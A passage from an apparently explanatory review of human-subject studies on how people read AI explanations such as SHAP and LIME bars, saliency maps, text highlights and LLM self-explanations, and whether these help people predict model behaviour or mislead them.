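Wine C is the closest match, but the reader has forgotten it. Based on wines A and B alone, the probability of Type 2 is 0.184 / (0.184 + 0.152), or about 55%. With a slightly better memory, the reader would also recall wine C, which would have a weight of 0.082. The probability of Type 2 would then fall to 44%, and the reader would more likely predict Type 1.

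The matching strategies differ in which values they use to calculate the distance. A reader who tracks a fixed set compares the features whose average values differ most between the two labels, relative to their spread. A reader who matches on salient features compares only the features with the longest bars. The simulation reproduces the mistake of matching on importance by using the lengths of the bars instead of the measurements.

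Adding uses memory differently. For each feature $r$, the simulated reader recalls cases with a similar value of that one feature and guesses a direction $y_r$, either +1 or −1. It multiplies this by the length of the bar, $a_r^+$, and adds up the results:

$$P(y = 1) = \sigma\Bigl(\zeta \sum_r a_r^+ y_r\Bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any total into a probability, and $\zeta$ controls how strongly the reader responds to a small total. Signed bars show the direction of each feature's effect, so the reader doesn't need to remember anything. This makes predictions easier while the bars are visible, but it also lets a reader do well without learning how the classifier behaves.

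### What 335 people did

Bin Rawshan and colleagues recruited 335 people online for the main study, after a comprehension test had screened out another 165. They assigned each participant at random to one of the three displays and one of three datasets. One dataset was the wines, and the others were forest plots, classified by type of tree cover, and adults, classified by income. Each had five features and two labels. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases with feedback. They then predicted 18 outputs with the explanation visible and 18 without it, all without feedback. The group with no explanations took the same tests without bars.

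The table gives the percentage of outputs that participants predicted correctly. Tossing a coin would score 50%.

| Display | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bars, visible | 85.8 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| Unsigned bars, visible | 80.1 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| Signed bars, removed | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |
| Unsigned bars, removed | 73.7 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
| Never any bars | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

Visible signed bars helped on all three datasets, while visible unsigned bars gave a statistically significant advantage over no bars only on the income data. The result was most striking on the forest data, where participants with signed bars predicted almost every output correctly and those with unsigned bars did little better than those with none.

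However, a high score with signed bars mainly shows that people can add up the bars, which nearly reveal the model's output. Hase and Bansal object to testing forward simulation with the explanation in view for this reason. The explanation method may also have contributed to the forest score. The forest bars came from SHAP, whose scores and baseline sum exactly to the model's output, while the other two datasets used LIME, whose surrogate model can disagree with the model it explains. The datasets also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

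To find out how participants reasoned, Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted every strategy found for a display to each participant's 18 answers in a test and kept the best match. With signed bars visible, every participant whose answers did not look random matched adding. With unsigned bars visible, the shares varied by dataset:

| Strategy with unsigned bars | Share of test sessions |
|---|---|
| Adding attributions | 37–39% |
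| Tracking a fixed set of features | 22–35% |
| Matching on salient features | 18–37% |
| Matching on importance alone | 3–7% |

So between a fifth and a third of these sessions fitted a strategy that doesn't use the bars on the screen. Matching on importance, the clearest misreading, was rare. Another 14.2% of participants gave answers that looked random, and the comparisons between strategies exclude them.

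Adding was the most successful strategy. When unsigned bars were visible, participants whose answers fit adding predicted significantly more outputs correctly than those whose answers fit a fixed set, on all three datasets. Matching on salient features generally came second but did poorly on the wine data, where Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that linear explanations may have been misleading. They estimate that people who added considered between three and four of the five features on average, which would be enough to predict the wine with the −0.1 total correctly.

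This ranking is limited evidence of how well the strategies work. Nobody assigned the strategies, so the people who added may have been more attentive. The method is also partly circular, because it uses the same answers to identify each person's strategy and to measure their accuracy. Someone who predicts most outputs correctly, for whatever reason, will tend to match a strategy that usually gives the correct output. The think-aloud study makes it more credible that people reason in these ways, but teaching each strategy to a different group would better test how well the strategies work.

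The memory model's fit was also uneven. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared it with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network, all standard machine-learning models trained on the same practice cases. The memory model assigned the highest probability to participants' answers under all three displays. But on a measure that penalises extra adjustable parameters, the neural network and the nearest-neighbour method did better than the memory model for signed bars.

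### What people remembered

Tests without the bars better measure whether participants had built a mental model of the classifier. In the think-aloud study, some students tried to reconstruct the missing bars. One recalled that a pH of 3.9 had counted strongly against a label and reasoned that the lower value on the screen would count less. In the main study, between 32% and 65% of participants who had trained with signed bars, depending on the dataset, still seemed to add up the features' contributions after the bars disappeared. The others went back to using a fixed set of features.

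Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people who trained with explanations kept an advantage after the explanations were removed, but their statistical tests give this only limited support. They compared each type of bar on each dataset with the group that never saw bars, and only one of the six comparisons was significant. In that comparison, people who had used unsigned bars on the wine data scored 69.1%, against 61.3% for the group without bars. On the income data, people who had used signed bars were 11 points ahead, which might be a real benefit that the study was too small to confirm. On the forest data, accuracy for people who had used signed bars fell from 94.7% to 56.6% when the bars were removed, slightly below the group that never had them.

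Bars that change with every case may be hard to learn from, because the reader has to work out the general pattern. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied explanations that stay the same for every case. They trained a small neural network on six features of wines or mushrooms and approximated it with two kinds of surrogate. A linear surrogate gave people a fixed factor for each feature, to multiply by its value. A decision tree gave them a sequence of questions, such as whether the alcohol content was above 11%, that ended in a label.

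In a think-aloud study with 24 students, some who saw the factors did rough arithmetic and skipped the small products. Others remembered only whether each factor was positive or negative, and judged by eye whether the feature's value was high or low. When students used a tree, they followed the branches down from the top, which was simple while the tree was visible but easy to get wrong from memory. One student compared a measurement with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72.

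The same difference appeared among 340 online participants, who saw factors, a tree, or a mixture of the two. Hiding the tree reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 63.9% on wines and from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms. Hiding the factors made no significant difference. With the explanation visible, though, people predicted mushroom outputs more accurately from the tree (78.7%) than from the factors (65.6%), probably in part because the mushroom data are less linear. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much people would have learned from feedback alone.

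Participants then tried the harder task of changing one feature to flip the network's output. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with factors and 26.8% with a tree. Students in the think-aloud study had sometimes repeated an edit from an earlier case, whether or not it suited the new one.

A limitation of the surrogate may also have contributed, since a person could read the tree correctly and still be wrong about the network. The researchers had chosen cases so that each surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of them, but an edit creates a new case, on which the two may disagree. In simulations of wine participants who moved a feature across one of the visible tree's thresholds, the edit flipped the tree's output 61.3% of the time but the network's output only 33.2%.

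### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish an explanation's completeness, which is how much of the system it describes, from its soundness, which is how truthful each part of the description is. Unsigned bars can be sound about the features they show, but they are incomplete because they leave out the evidence on the other side. A surrogate may cover every feature but be unsound because it misdescribes how the model uses them.

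They tested both with a music recommender. It searched about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched a participant's favourite artists, and used their habits to suggest new artists. Then 100 decision trees voted on which songs by those artists the participant would like, based on features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen participants without a computer science background each heard up to eight recommended songs. After each song, they said why they thought the system had chosen it.

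The soundest explanations showed a sample of the actual trees. Less sound versions showed a single tree trained to imitate the vote, or a tree with only one feature. The most complete explanations listed all 15 similar listeners, gave the system's confidence in each song and included a flow chart of the whole process. The least complete listed five listeners and omitted the confidence score and the chart. Kulesza and colleagues compared four combinations:

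| Soundness | Completeness | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best mental-model scores; most trust |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly low scores |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores |
| Low | High | Second-best average score; the three lowest trust ratings |

The mental-model score was the number of correct statements a participant made about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the highest score was 8.4. People with highly complete explanations named an average of 5.5 features that the system used, compared with 4.3 for everyone else, and fewer that it didn't use (4.6 compared with 6.3). High soundness brought no similar gain, and people with highly sound explanations more often expressed uncertainty or asked for detail (7.0 times per person compared with 3.3). But people noticed when an explanation was too simple.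 One participant with the single-feature tree couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing and no other feature did.

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, but each group had only four or five people, so this is tentative and needs further testing. The scoring also favoured completeness. People who had received more facts about the recommender could say more correct things about it, and naming any feature the system used counted as correct, even if it had little to do with the song. An unsound explanation could therefore mislead people about a particular recommendation without lowering their score much.

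All participants had a sheet listing every song feature available to the system, but each person at some point assumed the system used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One asked whether the computer took the lyrics into account, even after reading the sheet several times.

A larger experiment found that soundness matters a great deal when people have only the highlights to guide them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line charts and asked them to predict the labels given by a simulated classifier. The label depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a highlight marked where to look. When the highlight covered exactly the right stretch, people predicted 69.0% of the labels correctly. Accuracy was 62.5% when 85% of the highlight was in the right place, 54.4% at 70%, and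 52.5% at 55%, which is close to guessing. The difference between 69.0% and 62.5% was too uncertain to show whether small errors in the highlight matter.

People who predicted the labels well could not always describe the classifier's rule. Among people with perfect highlights, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels, but only 12 of them described the rule correctly. Nine described a wrong rule and two described none. Baer and colleagues note that some may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. Others may have learned how to use the highlight without understanding the classifier.

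### More features and other readers

A reader can add five bars at a glance but won't add up the red and green shading on 300 words of a film review. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used their memory model to simulate wine tasks with one to nine features. As the number of features increased, the simulated readers became less accurate without an explanation and more accurate with signed bars. They present this as a hypothesis for future experiments, and most texts have far more than nine words.

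The participants were students and online workers, and the researchers chose datasets where prior knowledge would matter little. A doctor who has seen hundreds of highlighted patient records might develop other strategies. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest recalling earlier cases with a similar pattern of signed scores, a strategy none of their students used. This would avoid the main fault of matching on unsigned importance, because the signs would show which label each measurement favours.

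Participants in these tasks also only had to predict what the model would do. Catching the model's errors requires knowledge of the subject as well, so a strategy that works well for predicting outputs may work poorly for catching errors.

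## What do people read into a highlight that it does not say?

A highlight shows which parts of the input mattered, but readers usually also want to know how the model used them, so they supply their own explanation. When that explanation is wrong, the cause may be the method that computed the scores, the display, or the reader's assumptions, and each needs a different fix.

### Summary or evidence?

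Suppose a display marks "moving" and "never dull" in the film review, and the output is "positive". One reader may think the model reduced the review to those words and then used them to produce its output. Another may think the model produced its output first and then selected words to support it. Jacovi and Goldberg call these two readings summarising and evidencing. The difference matters to anyone who wants to dispute the output, because only the marked words could have influenced it if the highlight is a summary, while any word in the review may have done so if the highlight is evidence.

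The first reading can be false even for models that seem to guarantee it. In a select-predict model, one component (the selector) picks some words and hides the rest, and a second (the predictor) produces the output from the words that remain. Researchers usually accept these highlights as faithful because the predictor receives only those words, but the selector may already have made the decision.

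Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and to pick words that a person would pick. It reacts to "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". The highlight looks sensible, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the output.

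A selector could also signal its decision through the pattern of the marks, such as by marking the start of the text for one label and the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether such signals could exist, they trained a separate classifier to guess the outputs of three select-predict models from only the positions of the marked words. On news stories with four possible topics, where random guessing scores 25%, the classifier scored between 35% and 42%. The positions therefore contain some information about the output. That doesn't prove that the predictor uses it, and stories on different topics may just have their informative words in different places.

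The method is at fault in both cases, since a reader who believes that the predictor made the decision has drawn a reasonable conclusion from the way the model is built. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order of steps:

1. The predictor decides from the full text.
2. The selector picks some words.
3. The system checks that the predictor gives the same output from those words alone.

These highlights are evidence for the output, and the model keeps its accuracy because it decides from the whole text. But many different sets of words can pass the check, so a reader who takes the marked words for a complete summary will be wrong. A note next to the highlight could prevent that mistake.

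### The missing parts of the story

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) traces the gap to the way people explain one another's actions. Folk concepts of behaviour are the categories people use, without training, to make sense of what somebody did. People readily apply them to machines too. In the paper's example, a self-driving car crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera makes the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car drives too fast, and a hidden bump throws it off the road.

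| Part of the story | In the crash |
|---|---|
| Representation cause: what shaped the actor's view of the situation | The sign and the debris on the camera |
| Internal representation: the actor's view | The speed limit is 50 km/h |
| External cause: what changed the outcome but not the actor's view | The bump |
| Contrast case: a similar situation that turned out differently | The same drive with a clean camera |

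A highlight on a text supplies only the representation cause. If a classifier labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" positive and the display marks "Mexican", readers learn that the word affected the output, but not how the classifier interpreted it or which replacement would have changed the result. Someone who thinks the classifier responded to a country will expect a change to "Indian" to alter the result, while someone who thinks it responded to a type of food will expect "fish" to do so. Changing the highlight colours would not supply this information, because the method never computed it. A reader can test both replacements to see whether either changes the result.

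Jacovi and colleagues base their argument on earlier psychology research and did not test readers. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) provides some direct evidence that people fill such gaps. Its participants generally read the ranking of features correctly from a feature-importance display, but four also took the sign and size of a feature's score as a guide to how the feature should change, which the score does not show. For example, if a lender's model favours applicants aged between 30 and 50, a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old could both get a negative score for age, although one would do better if older and the other if younger.

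People made similar mistakes with other displays, which were accurate but did not show how important each feature was. Some participants saw the smallest change to the input that would alter the output, and seven of them assumed that the changed features had mattered most to the original prediction. When the display was a curve of how the prediction varies with one feature, every participant tried to infer the feature's importance from the curve's shape.

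### The map a person would have drawn

People can fill in what a highlight on a picture leaves out by asking where they would have looked. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) express this idea as a formula in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They propose that people start by expecting a model to classify a picture as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn for each possible label. The closer the match, the more they believe that the model chose that label.

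Let $x$ be the picture, $m$ the saliency map and $c$ a label. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the reader's belief that the model chose $c$:

$$P(c \mid m, x) = \frac{p(m \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(m \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

The prior $P(c \mid x)$ is what the reader believed before seeing the map. The likelihood $p(m \mid c, x)$ is how probable it is that the reader would have offered this map as the explanation for label $c$. It depends on the similarity between $m$ and $d_c$, the map that people draw for that label:

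$$p(m \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\bigl[-\lambda(1 - s_c)\bigr], \qquad s_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, d_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_{c,i}^2}}$$

The sums run over the pixels. The similarity $s_c$ is 1 if the two maps spread their emphasis in the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap. The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly belief falls as the maps diverge. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalisation, which describes how people extend what they know about one thing to similar things.

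In an example with made-up numbers, a model classifies a photograph of a toaster and a quill. Before seeing the saliency map, a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the model answered "toaster" and a 30% chance that it answered "quill". The saliency map has a similarity of 0.2 to the map people draw for "toaster" and 0.8 to the one they draw for "quill". With $\lambda = 4$, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by $e^{4 \times 0.6}$, or about 11, and the reader's belief in "quill" rises from 30% to about 83%.

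To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs and an image classifier that had mislabelled 59 of them. Participants judged whether the classifier had given the true label or a plausible wrong one. A group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and their answers supplied the prior. Another 46 also saw saliency maps. Two further groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew the regions they thought important for the true label or the wrong one.

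Without maps, people expected the classifier to be right 73% of the time, although it was right on only about a third of the photographs. The maps made people's predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate where the classifier was wrong, and slightly less accurate where it was right. The formula's predictions for individual photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

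That correlation makes the theory look stronger than it is, because the formula starts from the answers of people who saw the same photographs without maps. Comparison with the prior alone is a better test, and adding the likelihood gave a modest but statistically significant improvement. The theory also did better than two variants with a less natural measure of similarity or a different curve. A weakness of the drawing task is that people were told simply to enclose the object for the true label, but for the wrong label they had to guess which regions "the robot" had attended to.

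On 33 of the 89 photographs, the maps made people's predictions less accurate. Yang and colleagues call these explanations poor, but the theory allows for another cause. A classifier can reach the right label by relying on something that no person would have circled. An accurate map of that would look wrong to readers who assume that the classifier relies on the same features as people do, and they would conclude that it had made a mistake.

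A map that matches human judgement can also mislead. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that attribution methods may favour visually prominent features, whether or not they are informative. Brain lesions in scans and cancerous cells in tissue images often stand out, so a map that highlights a lesion may agree with the one a radiologist would draw even if the model relied on something else. A reader who judges maps by their resemblance to human ones cannot detect this fault in the method.

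### Dog rather than cat

People who ask why a model chose a label usually have an alternative in mind, but a saliency map does not show which alternative it rules out.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies maps by two properties. The reference frame is either a single label ("why husky?") or a contrast ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The granularity is either a narrow class, such as huskies, or a broad group, such as dogs. A map that marks fur texture may explain why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but it would be irrelevant to why the model chose "dog" over "cat".

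An invented example shows how much the answer can change. Suppose the muzzle adds 2.0 to a network's score for "husky", 1.9 to "shih-tzu" and 0.2 to "cat", and the fur adds 1.5, 0.1 and 0.8 to the same three scores. A contrast is the difference between two scores, and the score for "dog" is the average of the two breeds' scores.

| Question | Muzzle | Fur |
|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | 2.0 | 1.5 |
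| Why husky rather than shih-tzu? | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Why dog rather than cat? | 1.75 | 0 |

All three rows are accurate, but a reader who is thinking of cats when they see the second map will conclude that the network uses fur to tell dogs from cats. If the problem is in the display because it omits the question, a caption would fix it. The problem is in the method if it can compute only the first row, as is true of most saliency methods. Elisha and colleagues adapted several methods to produce contrastive maps, then tested them by blacking out the marked pixels and measuring how the network's probabilities changed. They did not test readers, so we don't know how often people assume the wrong contrast.

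### Long words and strong words

Readers misread even the simplest message of a highlight, that one word mattered more than another. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word shaded a lighter or darker red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any effect of a word's length or meaning on the ratings had to come from the reader or the display.

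Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats each rating as a sum of separate curves, one for the shade and one for each other property, and allows for differences between people and between sentences. The shade had by far the largest effect, as it should. Several other properties also made a difference:

- Longer words got higher ratings up to about eight letters, after which the ratings fell again.
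- Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones.
- A word got a higher rating if its shade was strong compared with its neighbours' shades.
- Ratings rose over the course of the session.

The workers' comments help explain some of these results. One worker gave a full stop highlighted in red a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. They were judging how important it would be to a person rather than to the model. The higher ratings for emotional words suggest that workers judged those words the same way, which resembles how people in Yang and colleagues' theory project their own judgement onto the model.

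Word length is the best-supported of these distortions. Its effect appeared again in a German study with 25 participants and a fact-checking task, as did the effects of sentence length and session order. In a third study, which used scores from a real attribution method, word length and relative shade still mattered, but sentence length, emotional strength and session order had no significant effect. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of word length and session order on Wikipedia sentences, with both random scores and SHAP values.

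The effect of word length is also the easiest to attribute to the display, since a longer word gets a larger patch of colour. Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with a bar chart that gives every word a bar of the same width, and the effect disappeared. They also tried correcting the colours, using their statistical model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate and making those words paler or darker. This removed the drift over the session but introduced a new distortion by word length, and the colours on the screen no longer matched the method's scores. Neither remedy removed most of the other effects.

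These studies measured how important words seemed to people, and nobody can say what the correct rating for a given shade would be. They also don't show whether overrating a long word leads anyone to a wrong prediction or a bad decision.

### First impressions

People's impressions of a model also depend on which cases they see first. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) had 110 students check whether a kitchen's staff had followed a list of rules, using a system that searches cooking videos for activities such as cutting a carrot. Four rules involved things the system recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. Some students began with the rules that showed the system's strengths, and others with those that showed its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations,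 which marked the relevant parts of the video and listed what the system had detected there.

Students who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to relying on the system too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at. Explanations didn't significantly change either result. They also didn't help students predict the system's answers. Accuracy was about 60% with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing, although students with explanations felt more confident.

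The difference between the groups came from how people weigh early experience. The order was random and everyone worked through the same rules, so the method and the look of the display can't explain it. A designer can influence how people weigh early experience by choosing the first examples. Nourani and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a guided introduction that mostly shows strengths along with some errors, which it explains. The search screen may have added another problem, because videos the system had wrongly included were easier to spot than those it had missed.

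### From the model to the world

People go furthest beyond what a highlight shows when they treat what a model does as evidence of how the world works. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) measured this in two experiments in *Expl(AI)ned*. In the first, 607 people decided whether to lend money to strangers. They could keep 10 units or lend them, which returned 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. They saw ten traits of each borrower, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. Everyone made ten decisions alone, then 20 with a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then the first ten again without help. One group also saw LIME bars. Nobody learned during the experiment whether a loan had been repaid.

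The bars showed that the model relied mostly on competitiveness, which counted against repayment, and patience, which counted in favour. People who saw the bars gave both traits more weight, and kept doing so after the bars were removed. The bars also showed that agreeableness, the trait people had relied on most, hardly mattered to the model. People gave it less weight while the bars were visible, then went back to weighting it as they had before. Predictions without bars had no significant lasting effect on the weight people gave to any trait.

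The bars also led to worse decisions. People who saw bars alongside the prediction made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only the prediction. Much of the difference came from very competitive borrowers whom the model expected to repay. People who saw bars refused 46.5% of these loans, while those who didn't refused 21.2%. The prediction already reflected competitiveness, so people who refused a loan because of a long negative bar were in effect counting the trait twice.

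In the second experiment, 153 German property professionals estimated the price per square metre of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. Before and after the main task, they said how much they thought the city, a balcony and the local share of Green voters added to the price. Those who saw SHAP values in euros changed these beliefs by an average of €299, compared with €165 for those who saw only the model's predictions.

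Bauer and colleagues found that experts shifted their beliefs further towards SHAP values that agreed with them. An explanation counted as confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's earlier belief. When experts held a belief confidently, every €100 in the SHAP value went with a shift of about €45 if the explanation confirmed the belief and about €15 if it contradicted it. For less confident beliefs, agreement made no significant difference. Bauer and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already thinks. But the experts may have been partly justified, since people who are unsure how good a model is have reason to trust it less when it contradicts something they know well.

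Experts who had seen SHAP values also applied their new beliefs to a city the model had never covered. At the end of the experiment, every expert priced one flat in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. For a flat in a district with few Green voters, those who had seen SHAP values gave an average of €3,140, and those who had seen only predictions gave €5,141. In a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600, though this difference is less certain. Overall, the estimates of those who had seen SHAP values were no more or less accurate, so the experiment does not show that the new beliefs did harm.

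Trained researchers make the same mistake. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business studies that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% of them had problematic interpretations of the scores, such as treating a positive SHAP value as proof that a factor promotes an outcome. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists other misreadings from published papers, including the belief that raising a feature by one unit changes the prediction by the feature's score. Suppose a linear model adds €30 to a flat's price for every square metre, and the average flat has 70 square metres. A flat with 80 square metres gets a SHAP value of €300 for its size, but one more square metre would add only €30.

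The SHAP values in these cases can be perfectly accurate about the model, but a reader who sees "+€652" next to "Green voters" may take the amount as a fact about housing. A clearer label, such as "compared with this model's average prediction", might discourage that, though no label can show whether Green voters raise prices or just tend to live in expensive districts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that answering such a question takes a separate model of cause and effect, which neither LIME nor SHAP provides.

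## Do explanations help people predict a model's behaviour?

Overrating the importance of a long word in a highlight is harmful only if it leads the reader to mispredict the model's behaviour. Experimenters can test this by asking people to predict what the model will do. The test has a right answer, because they can run the model and check its output. It also fits Norman's view that the purpose of a mental model is prediction.

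Prediction is an incomplete test of understanding. People may predict well from a cue without knowing the underlying rule, as some did in Baer and colleagues' experiment with line charts. They may also predict an output without knowing whether it is right.

### Highlights, rules and visible arithmetic

Hase and Bansal set out to measure how much an explanation adds to the predictions people can make anyway. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The students predicted how neural networks would label sentences from film reviews, or whether the networks would classify people in census records as earning more than $50,000. They made each prediction twice, first without explanations and then with one of five kinds:

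- LIME weights for five features
- an "anchor", a short rule listing words or values that almost guarantee the output
- a path of small edits that ends with the output flipping
- a prototype, the stored example most similar to the input
- a composite of the other four

Students made about half their predictions on new inputs (forward simulation) and the rest on edited inputs (counterfactual simulation). The networks were wrong on half the inputs, so students could not do well by naming the true label. The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations. The first two columns group the answers by subject, and the last two group the same answers by type of test.

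| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Path of edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these twenty changes, LIME on income records and prototypes on edited inputs, are statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, so even these two need to be replicated. The margins of error are wide, roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could have missed real benefits elsewhere in the table.

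In one failure, a network labelled the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" flipped the output to negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right. The anchor rule applied to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it did not cover the edited version. LIME gave all three replaced words tiny weights, so readers would not have expected the flip. Both explanations described the original review without showing what the output depended on.

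Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted students' accuracy. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. The composite method got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve students' predictions.

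A model simple enough to show in full might avoid these problems. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. The model estimated New York apartment prices by multiplying each feature by a fixed number and adding up the results. Participants saw a version with either two or eight features, and with the multipliers either visible or hidden. All four versions gave the same estimates for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from the presentation.

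In the first experiment, 1,250 people looked at apartments. Those given a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature model's arithmetic predicted its output best, while those who could see the eight-feature model's arithmetic did worse than even the people who saw no arithmetic. Seeing the two-feature model's arithmetic did not make people follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

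The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the model's multipliers gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. The other was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and people who could see the multipliers estimated its price less accurately. Both results held among 750 new participants, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

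Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the model's arithmetic distracted people from the apartment's details. In their third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a visible model then corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note pointed out the apartments with odd layouts, and the disadvantage of the visible model nearly disappeared. This supports the distraction theory. It also means that people can be good at predicting a model but poor at catching its mistakes, even when the cause is on the screen.

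Predicting where a model will fail is a separate skill, which Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. Their 45 participants saw English machine translations of spoken French and chose which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate program then answered a question using the resulting text. Participants earned points when the program answered correctly, but earned fewer the more sentences they had sent to the translator.

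| Help given | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Likely errors highlighted | 70.0% | 38.5 |

People shown highlights often sent off whatever was highlighted. They got the most correct answers but the lowest score, because many of their requests were unnecessary. The highlights were also better than a real user would get, since the program that made them had access to a correct English version. The ranking is tentative because each group had 15 people with mixed French ability, but it shows how an explanation can improve results without teaching people where the system fails.

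### Confidence without accuracy

Self-explanations might do better, because a language model can state a general reason that also applies to other questions. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Each volunteer saw a yes/no question (like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"), GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasoning. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

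Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or two more correct predictions in every hundred, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The small gain in accuracy gave people little reason to feel so much more confident. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from doing the task a second time, since no group went through both phases without explanations.

The result varied with the way the researchers altered the question:

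| Altered question | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Key term swapped for a related one | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Quantity changed, such as "all" to "some" | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Premise changed, as in "if A is not B but C" | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

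Each row covers 100 questions, so the largest gain is six questions, and differences this small could be chance. The gaps between rows are much larger. When a premise changed, people did worse than a coin toss even when they saw the explanation.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion that the model also applies to the new question. One explanation mentioned a national programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students. A volunteer used eligibility to predict what GPT-4 would say about whether a few students are guaranteed lunch, and GPT-4 did apply that criterion.

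Other explanations did not cover what the altered question had changed. Asked whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, GPT-4 had said yes "if all conditions align". The altered question changed one of the conditions, and the participant couldn't tell whether the answer would still hold. When the altered question was almost a paraphrase, people usually assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its answer. They were often right, so the explanation could add little to their predictions.

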